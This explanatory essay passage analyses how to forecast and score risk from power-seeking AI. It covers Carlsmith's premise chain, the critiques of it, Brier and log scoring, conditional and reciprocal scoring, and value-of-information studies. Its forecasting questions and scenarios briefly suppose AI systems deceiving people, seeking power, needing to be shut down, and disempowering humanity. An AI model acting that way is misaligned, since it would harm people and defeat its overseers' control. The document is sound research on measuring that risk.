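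### Steps the outcome can do without

Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place because Trump already had enough delegates. Carlsmith allowed only a percentage point or two for other routes to catastrophe. Soares thought they added more risk, mainly from people deploying dangerous systems by accident and from "weird and surprising" violations of some clause in the premises. Carlsmith answered that almost any story of catastrophe from power-seeking AI includes trillion-dollar damage and the loss of human power, and that the main stories also include strong incentives and hard alignment. He did not think the remaining routes came close to half of the total risk. *Multiple stages of fallacy* similarly argues that critics give too much weight to omitted routes and too little to the dependence between steps.

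Survival can be split into steps as well. In Soares's example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem turns out to be pretty easy, and the research community takes it seriously and is competent. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares said were not his own, give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith had already rewritten his argument as a claim that humanity will be fine, and got 95%, but Soares noted that in that version any one of several things is enough to save us. That version only restates his 5% chance of catastrophe as a chance of survival. A fair test would make survival, too, depend on several things all going right.

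Carlsmith found the example helpful but saw that not all of its steps are required. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If the chance of survival is 50% when at least one of the three is missing, the overall chance is 22.5% plus half of the remaining 77.5%, or about 61%. The survival chain therefore mistakenly treats optional steps as required, this time in the pessimists' favour.

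Lifland's version of the complaint seems to me to avoid that problem, because he would have forecasters ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which nobody will deploy AI that takes over.

Board-game players think this way when they aim for a position from which they are very likely to win. Lifland worries that Carlsmith's steps lead readers to picture one dangerous system and ask whether people would stop it, even though people would have to stop every such system. Carlsmith agreed that this mattered, but thought that forecasting good outcomes in general would bring in too many other issues, such as misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI.

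Splitting also has defenders. Jeff Kaufman had estimated step by step the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work, and Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that someone estimating a large, uncertain thing all at once has little to base the estimate on. Writing out the steps makes them think about each one and helps against the planning fallacy, the habit of overlooking what can go wrong. Carlsmith adds that multiplying is right for claims that really do need many things to happen, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you.

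### The 2.6% estimate

The dispute resumed in 2025, when a philosophy blogger reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He listed five things that might prevent misaligned AI from killing or disempowering everyone, and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
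| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| They are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, replied that the estimate makes all three mistakes. Anticipating this objection, the reviewer had said that he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the earlier safeguards, and that his case differed from Silver's because much would still be uncertain even after several safeguards had failed.

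Harms answered that saying so isn't enough. He objected in particular to the reviewer taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging each step by general experience instead of its details. He wrote that someone using that method could give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years and arrive at a 63% chance that everyone dies.

Harms's complaint about updating has some merit. If ordinary training failed to make AI safe, that would suggest that alignment is hard, so better methods would seem less likely to work than they had before. The reviewer may have allowed for this, since he expects AI systems to help with the research, but the table doesn't show it. Lowering both the second 70% and the 60% to 40% would triple his answer to 7.8%.

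The complaint about omitted routes is weaker. Harms mentions people who misuse AI, a single rogue system among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of power through competition. The reviewer had counted misuse separately, at about 8%, so his figure for AI catastrophe of every kind was closer to 10% than to 2.6%. A reluctance to give extreme probabilities may have shaped his answer, since five steps at 50% each would give 3.1%, which is close to his 2.6%. But someone who had considered each safeguard carefully and found the odds about even would get the same result.

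### Does uncertainty about each premise lower the risk?

The health economist who surveyed 42 forum readers drew a more hopeful conclusion from their answers, that we probably live in a low-risk world, and gave a best estimate of 1.6%. He called this "dissolving" AI risk. He borrowed his method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it in 2018 to study why we see no aliens. For each step, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random, and then it multiplies the chosen answers together. After 5,000 rounds, about half of the products were below 3%, while around one in twenty was above 50%.

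Suppose an argument has two independent premises, and each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of being true. The chance that both are true is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with each case equally likely. It is below 10% in three of the four cases because one low number is enough to make the product low. But the average of the four is 25%, which is what a forecaster would get by giving each premise 50% and multiplying. Uncertainty about the premises makes low-risk cases common here without lowering the overall risk.

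The 1.6% is lower because it is the geometric mean of the odds (the 5,000th root of all 5,000 odds multiplied together), not an ordinary average. In the two-premise case, the geometric mean gives 12.5%. Anyone who offered bets at those odds would lose money, since both premises come true a quarter of the time. The ordinary average of the 5,000 products was about 9.6%.

Even 9.6% depends on picking each answer from a different person. When the health economist multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the average was about 17.3%. Some missing answers make the two figures harder to compare, but the likely reason for the gap is that people who gave high answers to one step tended to give high answers to others, a pattern that is lost when respondents are mixed. In the small example, the average rises from 25% to 41% if the premises are either both at 10% or both at 90%.

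Calling the products "worlds" is also a stretch. They are combinations of opinions, and a low product doesn't mean that some fact about the world makes the risk low. Distinguishing low-risk worlds from high-risk ones is useful when there is such a fact and people can find it out. The health economist gives the example of a house that seems to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. If the chance is really 50% when a bad electrician did the wiring and 1% when he didn't, the owner should find out who did it.

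### When unlikely premises come true

Someone who gave low odds to several premises that all came true should usually raise their odds for the later premises too, because the misses are evidence about their own judgement. *Multiple stages of fallacy* compares them to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, then on Walmart, then on Pfizer. The trader has learned nothing about Boeing, but should hesitate to bet against the market on it.

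The post also gives a mathematical version, about a logical inductor, an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. If a simple enough procedure produces a series of statements consistent with the reasoner's axioms, the probability of the next statement, given that all earlier ones are true, approaches 100% as the series grows. But the theorem is about the long run, and Carlsmith's argument has only six premises.

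For a short argument, it is more practical to keep two sets of numbers and shift weight between them. Suppose a forecaster thinks Carlsmith's numbers have an 80% chance of being the better guide and Soares's have a 20% chance. Soares's numbers for the six steps were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. The first three premises then come true. Soares had given them a joint probability of 76.5% and Carlsmith 20.8%, so the weight on Soares rises from 20% to 48%. The remaining three premises have a joint probability of 90% on Soares's numbers and 25% on Carlsmith's, so the forecaster's probability of catastrophe is now 56%, compared with 38% under the old weights.

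In the forecaster's original mixture, dividing the 18% probability of the whole argument by the 32% probability of the first three premises gives the same 56%. Someone whose probabilities for the later premises already allowed for this shift should not raise them again.

The shift also doesn't always go towards the pessimists, because it favours whoever thought the events more likely, even if they are less worried about what follows. The superforecasters gave Carlsmith's first three premises a joint probability of 42%, twice his own figure. Someone who began by trusting the two equally should trust the superforecasters twice as much as Carlsmith once those premises come true. That person's probability for the last three premises would then fall from 12.6% to 8.6%.

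The inference is weak when the premises have little in common. Carlsmith told Soares that the difficulty of alignment seems fairly unrelated to when powerful AI arrives or how well society responds. The best link he could suggest was that some people might be "right about stuff" in general. A forecaster who was wrong about the speed of computer hardware has some reason to doubt their views on alignment, but much less reason to doubt their view on whether a future run by AI systems would be bad.

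When a premise comes true, people may also react in ways that make the next one less likely. Carlsmith expects that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, governments would ban research and might threaten to bomb one another's computing centres. But Soares calls Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicted that it would not even end research that makes viruses more dangerous. A forecaster who gave trillion-dollar damage a low probability and then sees it happen has to account both for having been too optimistic about AI and for the world now being more frightened of it than they had assumed.

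## How can forecasters be scored on a chain of premises?

Anyone who wants to shift trust between Carlsmith, Soares and the superforecasters as premises resolve needs a way to score their forecasts. Forecasters mostly use two formulas for this. In both, p is the probability that someone gave to an event, and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

- The Brier score is (p − y)². It is a penalty, so lower is better.
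- The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened: ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it didn't. The best possible score is zero, and anyone who was less than certain of the outcome gets a negative number.

Carlsmith gave his first premise a 65% probability. If it comes true, his Brier score for it will be 0.12 and his log score −0.43. If it fails, the scores will be 0.42 and −1.05.

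### Why honesty pays

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes q but reports p. The Brier penalty they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The report affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when p equals q. The log score they should expect is

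q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The expected score changes with p at the rate q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q. The expected score therefore peaks at p = q.

Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the example of the absolute score, which uses the distance between p and y. Someone who believes 65% expects an error of 0.455 if they report 65%, but only 0.35 if they report 100%, so this rule rewards exaggeration.

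Prizes can also undermine a proper scoring rule. Sempere and Lawsen point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that people have a reason to distort their probabilities when only the top few places in a tournament earn money. A forecaster who agrees with everyone else will rarely come first, but might by putting 95% on every premise instead. Metaculus now divides its prize money according to how much and how accurately people forecast, which weakens this incentive.

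The Brier and log scores differ most over small probabilities. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares them for an event whose true probability is 0.1%. Forecasts of 0.01% and 0.19% are equally far from the truth, and on average they lose equally under the Brier score. Under the log score, the lower forecast loses about five times as much as the higher one. This is a reason to use the log score for catastrophes, where a forecast that is too low is probably the more dangerous mistake.

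A drawback of the log score is that someone who gave 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) speculates that such large losses could make trainees too afraid to make confident forecasts. If so, the log score would encourage them to avoid probabilities near 100%, the habit Soares complained of.

### Adding up the links

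For arguments with several steps, the log score has an advantage that follows from the chain rule in two lines:

ln P(1 and 2 and … and n) = ln [P(1) × P(2|1) × … × P(n|1 to n−1)]

= ln P(1) + ln P(2|1) + … + ln P(n|1 to n−1)

The score for the chain is the sum of the scores for its links. If a premise fails, its term becomes the logarithm of one minus its probability, and the sum ends there. The total is the score for the exact path that events took, such as "the first two premises came true and the third failed", rather than for the cruder question of whether all the premises came true.

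The Brier score doesn't add up in this way. Suppose two premises come true, and one forecaster gave them 50% each while another gave them 90% and 30%. If each premise is scored separately, their penalties are 0.25 + 0.25 and 0.01 + 0.49, so they tie at 0.50. If they are instead scored on whether both premises come true, their forecasts are 25% and 27%, the penalties are 0.56 and 0.53, and the second forecaster wins. Under the log score, the second forecaster wins by the same margin either way.

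Brier scores can be used on a chain of premises. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) shows that applying any proper scoring rule to each step and adding up the results gives another proper rule, so forecasters can't expect to gain by misreporting their probabilities. But the total Brier score depends on how the author divides the argument into premises. If every premise came true, Carlsmith's Brier penalty would be about 1.0 for his six-premise version, 1.2 for his three-premise version and 0.9 for a single forecast of 5%. His log scores for the six-premise and three-premise versions would be −2.97 and −3.09, and they differ only because the premises multiply to different probabilities (5.1% and 4.6%).

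The difference between two forecasters' log scores is also the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them, so it shows how far to shift trust from one to the other. The ratio can be pictured as the winnings of a bettor who starts with a dollar and stakes all their money on each premise at the odds Carlsmith's numbers imply, dividing it between yes and no in proportion to the superforecasters' probabilities. The amount left after each premise is the likelihood ratio. If Carlsmith's numbers are right, the bettor expects only to break even, and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however often anyone checks. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) shows that the log score is the only strictly proper rule that yields evidence of this kind. A running product built the same way from Brier scores shrinks towards zero and soon provides almost no information. This is a good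 reason to prefer the log score for premises about AI, which will resolve at irregular times, with people checking the tally after each one.

### Carlsmith against the superforecasters

If the first three premises come true, Carlsmith's log score will be −1.57 and the superforecasters' will be −0.87, treating their median forecasts as if they came from one person. The superforecasters would then lead by a likelihood ratio of 2.0, although they give the rest of the argument about one-fiftieth of the probability he does.

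The fourth premise, trillion-dollar damage, would change the scores sharply. If it comes true, Carlsmith's 65% beats the superforecasters' 25% by a ratio of 2.6, which turns their lead of 2.0 into a lead of 1.3 for him. If it fails, their lead grows to 4.3. There are seven ways for the whole argument to end:

| Ending | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Who leads, and by what ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
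| Systems not feasible | 35% | 20% | Carlsmith, 1.8 |
| Incentives not strong | 13% | 8% | Carlsmith, 1.6 |
| Alignment not much harder | 31.2% | 30.2% | Carlsmith, 1.03 |
| No trillion-dollar damage | 7.3% | 31.3% | Superforecasters, 4.3 |
| Humanity keeps its power | 8.1% | 9.9% | Superforecasters, 1.2 |
| The loss is not an existential catastrophe | 0.27% | 0.31% | Superforecasters, 1.2 |
| All six premises true | 5.1% | 0.2% | Carlsmith, 25 |

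Carlsmith doubted his first three premises more than the superforecasters did, so he would score better than them if any of those premises failed, even though his argument would fail too. Each early premise that comes true therefore counts in the superforecasters' favor here, not the worried side's.

A lead of 2.0 is not much evidence, since the superforecasters would have a 21% chance of gaining it even if Carlsmith's probabilities were exactly right. The comparison is also not quite fair, because the superforecasters gave their final answers two years after Carlsmith published his, and half a year after the release of ChatGPT. They may lead on the first premise just because they had seen more of the AI boom. The deadlines also favor the superforecasters, because any of the first three premises that resolves before 2070 will help them. The yearly forecasts that Lehmann recommends would let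 Carlsmith earn credit for his doubts with each year that passes without the systems.

This scoring doesn't test the argument itself. The superforecasters used Carlsmith's list of steps but assigned them different probabilities. If the first three premises come true, his argument will be stronger, because fewer steps will remain in doubt, but he will score worse than they do. A forecaster can also score well for bad reasons, such as giving a premise 90% after misreading it. Good scores on the premises also don't show whether catastrophe could happen in a way the argument leaves out. To test the claim that hard alignment leads to disaster, we would want to compare worlds where alignment is hard with worlds where it is easy, but we will observe only one world.

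### Branches that never happen

Every premise after the first is a conditional forecast, so scoring it requires a rule for when its condition fails. Metaculus (2023) introduced "conditional pairs" for this purpose. Each pair joins a parent question to a child question, and people forecast the child twice, once assuming the parent resolves as yes and once assuming no. In one early pair, the parent was whether Microsoft's Bing would have at least 5% of the search market by March 2024, and the child was whether the market value of Google's owner, Alphabet, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave the fall a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it didn't. If Bing falls short, Metaculus annuls the 56% forecast and scores only the 44% one.

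(An annulled question is different from an ambiguous one. Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but a key assumption has failed, and calls it ambiguous when nobody can establish the facts. It scores neither.)

Annulling a forecast when its condition fails keeps the scoring rule proper, because the report affects the score only if the condition holds, and in that case the honest conditional probability is the best answer. But the expected reward for accuracy shrinks as the forecast becomes less likely to be scored. The superforecasters' own estimates imply only about a 1 in 190 chance that a forecast on the sixth premise will be scored, so spending a week on it instead of entering a random number would be very unlikely to change a forecaster's score.

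Forecasts about rare branches can therefore go untested indefinitely. Two people might agree about everything except whether humanity would recover or be doomed after AI systems caused a trillion dollars of damage. Unless that damage occurs, their scores will be identical, even though the disagreement may be very important. A partial remedy is to also ask about a milder event, such as a billion dollars of damage, which is more likely to happen and would test some of the same beliefs. But the answers might not carry over to the larger disaster.

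Even when a condition comes true, forecasts that depend on it may go unscored for decades. Since August 2024, Metaculus has hosted a series in which people forecast the extinction question from McCaslin and colleagues, along with four of their indicator questions and a conditional pair for each. When an indicator resolves, Metaculus can annul one half of its pair, but the other half stays open until the extinction question resolves, and the series runs to July 2100. If the indicators resolve early, forecasters will quickly learn how well they predicted them, but may wait more than seventy years to learn whether they were right about what the indicators implied for extinction risk.

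### When a warning works

Some branches never occur because a forecast helped to prevent them. Suppose a forecaster warns of a 65% chance of trillion-dollar damage, governments impose strict controls, and the damage never happens. The forecaster's log score is −1.05, much worse than the −0.29 of someone who said 25%. The warning may have been right about what would happen if nobody acted, but if it was meant to predict what would actually happen, it left out the response it provoked.

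If a published forecast changes the outcome, neither scoring rule guarantees honesty any longer. Suppose the risk is 60% minus half of whatever figure the forecaster publishes, because a more alarming figure leads to more precautions. Publishing 60% would reduce the risk to 30%, making the forecast too high, while publishing 40% would reduce it to 40%, making the forecast accurate. But in this example the forecaster would expect a very slightly better Brier score from exaggerating to 42.5%, at which the true risk is 38.75%, because pushing the risk further from 50% makes the outcome easier to predict.

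It helps to split the forecast in advance, for example into 65% if governments don't adopt a specified set of controls by a certain date and 15% if they do. If governments adopt the controls and no damage follows, the 15% earns a good score and the 65% isn't scored. That seems right, since nobody has learned whether the 65% was accurate. The controls need a precise definition beforehand, or forecasters could later excuse any failed forecast by claiming that their warning had worked.

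The gap between 65% and 15% still doesn't measure how much good the controls do. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why, using the example of masks. A government is more likely to mandate masks when an epidemic is severe, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. Similarly, someone could think AI controls are very effective and still give a higher probability of disaster if governments adopt them, because frightened governments are a sign that things are going badly. Karger and colleagues propose asking what would happen if the policy began immediately and everything else stayed the same. That question is about the policy's causal effect, but it usually describes a world that nobody will observe, so ordinary scoring rules can't score the answer.

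### Finding the link that predicts badly

When cases repeat, forecasters can use scores to find which part of a model is at fault. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, called his framework for this the prequential approach, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". A forecasting system predicts each case using only the cases before it, and people judge it by how its predictions turn out. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he called the principle behind the approach "rather vague", but thought his later mathematical work with Vladimir Vovk gave it a lot of support.

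Cowell, Dawid and Spiegelhalter (1993), in *Sequential model criticism in probabilistic expert systems*, applied the approach to Bayesian networks, which are graphs of events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead into it. A "node monitor" adds up the log penalties (log scores without the minus sign) for one event across many cases. A "parent-child monitor" does the same, but only for cases in which the preceding events turned out in a particular way. That makes it the closest thing to a test of one premise given the premises before it. To see whether a total is alarming, one compares it with the total that the model itself expected:

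Z = (total penalty − expected penalty) / √(sum of the variances of the penalties)

By a common rule of thumb, a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is suspicious.

Statisticians tried these monitors on a network for diagnosing newborn babies referred to a London children's hospital. An expert had estimated that 70% of babies with lung disease would be reported as sick, but only 6 of 16 were. The monitor for that link reached 2.44, the highest of the 21 monitors. About one of the 21 would pass 1.96 by chance even if all the expert's estimates were right, so the result was a reason to recheck the link but didn't prove the expert wrong.

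Wilkerson and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Diagnostics for Chain Event Graphs*, extended the method to models built from event trees, which branch step by step as a chain of premises does. They tested it on data from a five-year study of children in Christchurch, New Zealand. An existing network fit the data on family background, family finances and hospital admissions acceptably, but its monitors for the number of stressful events in a family's life were 2.95 and 2.45. The parent-child monitor showed that much of the poor fit came from families with low social and economic status, which a single score for the network would have hidden.

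Carlsmith's argument provides only one case, which is too few for the method to work. If his first four premises came true, the monitor for the superforecasters' numbers would be about 0.2, which is unremarkable, even though they had given the fourth premise only a 25% chance. To use these monitors on AI, researchers would need a smaller chain that repeats. For each new AI system, for example, they could forecast whether it misbehaves in tests, whether its maker releases it anyway, whether it causes harm, and whether people contain the harm. Results from a hundred systems might show that forecasters predict misbehaviour well and containment badly, but those results might not apply to a system that could defeat humanity.

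### Scoring without an answer

Reciprocal scoring doesn't need the outcome, so the organiser can award prizes as soon as the forecasts are in, even on a question about 2100. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and answer well, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the truth.

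Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions that would resolve. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The Brier group could win prizes for accuracy under a version of the Brier score, the reciprocal group for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the lottery group by chance. On the main measure, where zero was the lottery group's average error and lower was better, the median was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used people's whole range of estimates instead of their middle one, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61) but better than the lottery group.

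They then used it to forecast how many American lives each of 13 Covid-19 policies would save, which cannot be observed. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters worked separately for two weeks in the summer of 2020. The teams' rankings of the policies for that year had a correlation of 0.83, but agreement does not guarantee accuracy. The forecasters' combined median for American deaths in 2020, without any new policy, was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000.

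The method has other weaknesses, most of which Karger and colleagues discuss. If everyone expects everyone else to give a lazy answer, the lazy answer wins the prize. Friends on opposite teams can collude. A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't is better off ignoring it, which is worrying for questions about AI, where a company's employees may know of incidents that outsiders have never heard of. Large teams reduce this last problem when each member has an independent chance of finding the information, which isn't the case for a secret inside one company. For example, if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it.

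*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring as a supplement to accuracy scores, and as a way to judge which questions are informative and which explanations are insightful. For AI catastrophe, the results would depend heavily on who is on the panel. The 2021 experiment tested reciprocal scoring on questions a few weeks ahead, where superforecasters have a proven record. If an organiser scored Carlsmith against the superforecasters' median, he would do best to answer 1%, even though he believes the probability is much higher. A superforecaster scored against a panel that shared Carlsmith's worries would likewise do best to answer 10%.

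## How do conditional trees find the intermediate questions worth asking?

Scoring rules evaluate forecasts on questions that have already been chosen. Carlsmith took his six premises from the structure of his own argument, and users of forecasting platforms tend to pick whatever interests them. Neither method reliably finds events that would be informative about the risk of extinction. In a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues asked people directly what would change their minds.

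A conditional tree starts with today's forecast of the ultimate question, splits into a yes branch and a no branch at each indicator question, and ends every branch with a new forecast of the ultimate question. It is a simple kind of Bayesian network, without the hidden causes that a fuller one can include. Interviewees learned the idea in about ten minutes.

### From an hour's conversation to a question

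The researchers interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk. The experts came from the researchers' networks and their funder's recommendations. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%.

Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer first asked for a forecast of extinction, then for events by about 2030 that the interviewee thought were at least 10% likely and would raise the forecast a lot. The interviewee chose the best one, added detail and gave a new forecast. They then repeated the exercise for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070, to build a path of increasingly serious warnings. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would win $1,000. Even so, interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events.

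A separate team turned these ideas into questions with deadlines and thresholds. One interviewee had imagined AI systems blacklisting large numbers of people from some important part of life while society responded weakly. This became the 2030 question about AI systems keeping 5% of citizens from voting, which also resolves as true if they shut enough people out of their money, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. The 5% is about twice the share of Americans who cannot vote because of a felony conviction. The team left out society's weak response, though it may have been much of what worried the interviewee.

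The interviews produced 75 questions, too many for anyone to forecast carefully, so eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. Five colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well ranked the questions on the experts' behalf. The researchers kept eleven of the 75, including two drawn at random from those both groups had ranked in the bottom half, to check the filter. They also added two popular questions from Metaculus.

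The same eight superforecasters then forecast all 13 questions and were told to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts each answered three or six questions drawn at random, so each question got only four to six expert answers. In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters forecast eight more platform questions and two interview questions that the filter had rejected.

The colleagues were poor stand-ins for the experts. They ranked the 2030 questions in roughly the opposite order. The experts ranked one of the two randomly drawn questions, about AI systems buying goods without human involvement, second among the 2030 questions. The experts may therefore never have seen some of the questions they would have found most informative.

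### Putting a number on an answer

The study measures a question by its value of information, or VOI:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The value of information (VOI) of an indicator question is the improvement in log score on the ultimate question that a forecaster expects from learning the indicator's answer. If an answer moves their forecast from b to a, the gain is how much better a forecaster who now believes a should expect to score by reporting a instead of b. VOI averages that gain over the two possible answers.

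Nothing could be more informative than the answer to the ultimate question itself, which would be worth the entropy of U:

H(U) = −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U))

Dividing VOI by this maximum gives the percent of maximum VOI, or POM VOI, which lets us compare people who start from very different forecasts. A 17% forecast of extinction has about 26 times as much entropy as a 0.25% forecast, so the person who made it would usually have a much higher raw VOI even if they found the question no more relevant.

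The most extreme answer in the 2030 set shows how the measure works. One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and gave only a 0.5% chance to AI systems shutting many people out of activities such as banking and voting. If that happened, this person's forecast of extinction would rise to 10%.

- Futures with both the event and extinction have a probability of 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, half of the original 0.1%. The other half, spread over the remaining 99.5% of futures, makes P(U|not c) about 0.05%.
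- If the event happens, the KL term is 0.367. Multiplied by 0.5%, it contributes 0.00183.
- If it doesn't happen, the KL term is 0.00015. Multiplied by 99.5%, it still contributes 0.00015.
- The VOI is the sum, 0.00198. The entropy of a 0.1% forecast is 0.00791, so the question achieves 25% of the maximum.

More than 90% of that value comes from an answer with a 1 in 200 chance. By comparison, if a forecaster at 1% gives an event a 40% chance and would move to 2% if it happened, the question has a POM VOI of about 6%. So a question can score high even when it is very unlikely to produce dramatic news.

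POM VOI is also the share of uncertainty that an answer removes on average, but a single answer can increase uncertainty. If the unlikely event happened, the superforecaster would go from near certainty that humanity survives to 10% on extinction, and would be much less certain. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scandal that cuts a candidate's chance of winning from 90% to 50%. By the KL measure, this provides 0.74 bits of information, although uncertainty rises by 0.53 bits. McCaslin and colleagues mistakenly equate the two measures for a single answer in a footnote, but this does not affect their results because they average over both answers.

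### What the forecasters found informative

The table gives each group's average POM VOI for 11 of the questions. The last column is blank where the researchers did not ask the experts.

| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% | |
| AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel or the like | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
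| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| An AI system's deception leads to a costly incident | 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| AI investment is high and signs of safety are poor | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
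| An AI passes a strict Turing test (from Metaculus) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Machines match graduate students in an exam (from Metaculus) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI systems buy goods without human involvement | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

For the superforecasters, nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. The highest-scoring popular question, whether OpenAI would announce a solution to aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the two kinds were equally informative (p = .025). Among later questions, the interview questions were on average eleven times as informative, but that gap could more easily be due to chance (p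 = .10).

The comparison is biased towards the interview questions. Platform users were not trying to write warnings of extinction, and two of their most popular questions, on whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess and whether AI would make a full-length film, both scored 0.00%. Most of the interview questions had already passed a filter that used quick forecasts from the same superforecasters. The two that the researchers drew at random from the bottom half scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the popular questions. Two questions are a small sample, but they suggest that interviews also produce plenty of uninformative questions, and that much of the gain came from filtering them out.

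The top two places also each depend on one person's answer. The superforecaster in the worked example accounted for most of the 3.55% average for the question about people losing access to banking and voting. The other seven averaged about 0.5%, which would put the question fifth rather than first among the eight for 2030. Its average relative risk was 13, meaning that forecasts of extinction would be 13 times as high if it resolved as true. That average combines one person's hundredfold increase with seven other forecasts that would hardly change on average. Without this one answer, the ninefold advantage over the platform questions would shrink to about sixfold.

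The question about a million deaths also owes its first place to one person's extreme answer. It was one of the two questions that the filter had rejected, probably because the filter ranked questions by the median forecast, which one extreme answer doesn't affect, while the final table ranks them by the mean. McCaslin and colleagues defend the mean because an unusual opinion among eight people may represent a whole faction in a larger population. That is a fair reason to ask more people, but not to trust the order of the table.

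No two questions differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers they had, the question about shutting down a power-seeking AI beat other late questions 87% of the time, compared with 67% for the question about a million deaths. The power-seeking question is probably the safer choice, despite its lower average.

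### Worried experts and sceptical superforecasters

The superforecasters, whose average forecast of extinction was 0.25%, mostly preferred questions about concrete harm. The experts, who averaged 17%, found questions about alignment and advanced capabilities more informative. The most informative question for them was whether there would still be no aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. On average, a yes would multiply the experts' forecast by 1.5 but the superforecasters' by 0.8, pushing the two groups further apart. The superforecasters may have reasoned that if there is no aligned AGI by then, there is probably no AGI at all. Because an answer can widen a disagreement, the study has a separate measure, value of discrimination, for how much an answer would reduce one.

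The experts also expected to learn much more from late questions than from early ones. Their average POM VOI was 5.9% for questions with deadlines between 2040 and 2070 and 0.63% for those resolving by 2030. The difference was statistically significant (p = .043) and remained so when any one question or person was removed. They considered the two sets about equally likely to resolve as true, so the difference came from how informative they expected the answers to be. If that is typical of worried people, the answers to even a well-chosen set of questions for 2030 will leave most of their worry unchanged.

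(The group averages cannot simply go into the VOI formula. For the experts' top question, they give a POM VOI of about 5%, not 14.7%, because the researchers calculated the score for each person first and then took the average.)

Small differences in a question's wording may change forecasts a great deal. On average, the experts' forecasts of extinction would nearly double if AI systems shut many people out of activities such as banking and voting. This surprised a reader of the study's online summary, because such a shock might also frighten governments into action. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that in another of its projects, an overlapping group of people worried about AI risk would have lowered their forecast after a warning shot that killed many people or did great damage, mostly for the reason the reader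 gave. People may expect society to respond better to deaths than to lost access to banking. The question didn't specify society's response, and what a forecaster assumed about it could have decided whether their forecast rose or fell.

It is also unclear why the two groups differ. Everyone in the study was either a worried expert or a sceptical superforecaster, so the difference could come from worry, forecasting skill or professional training.

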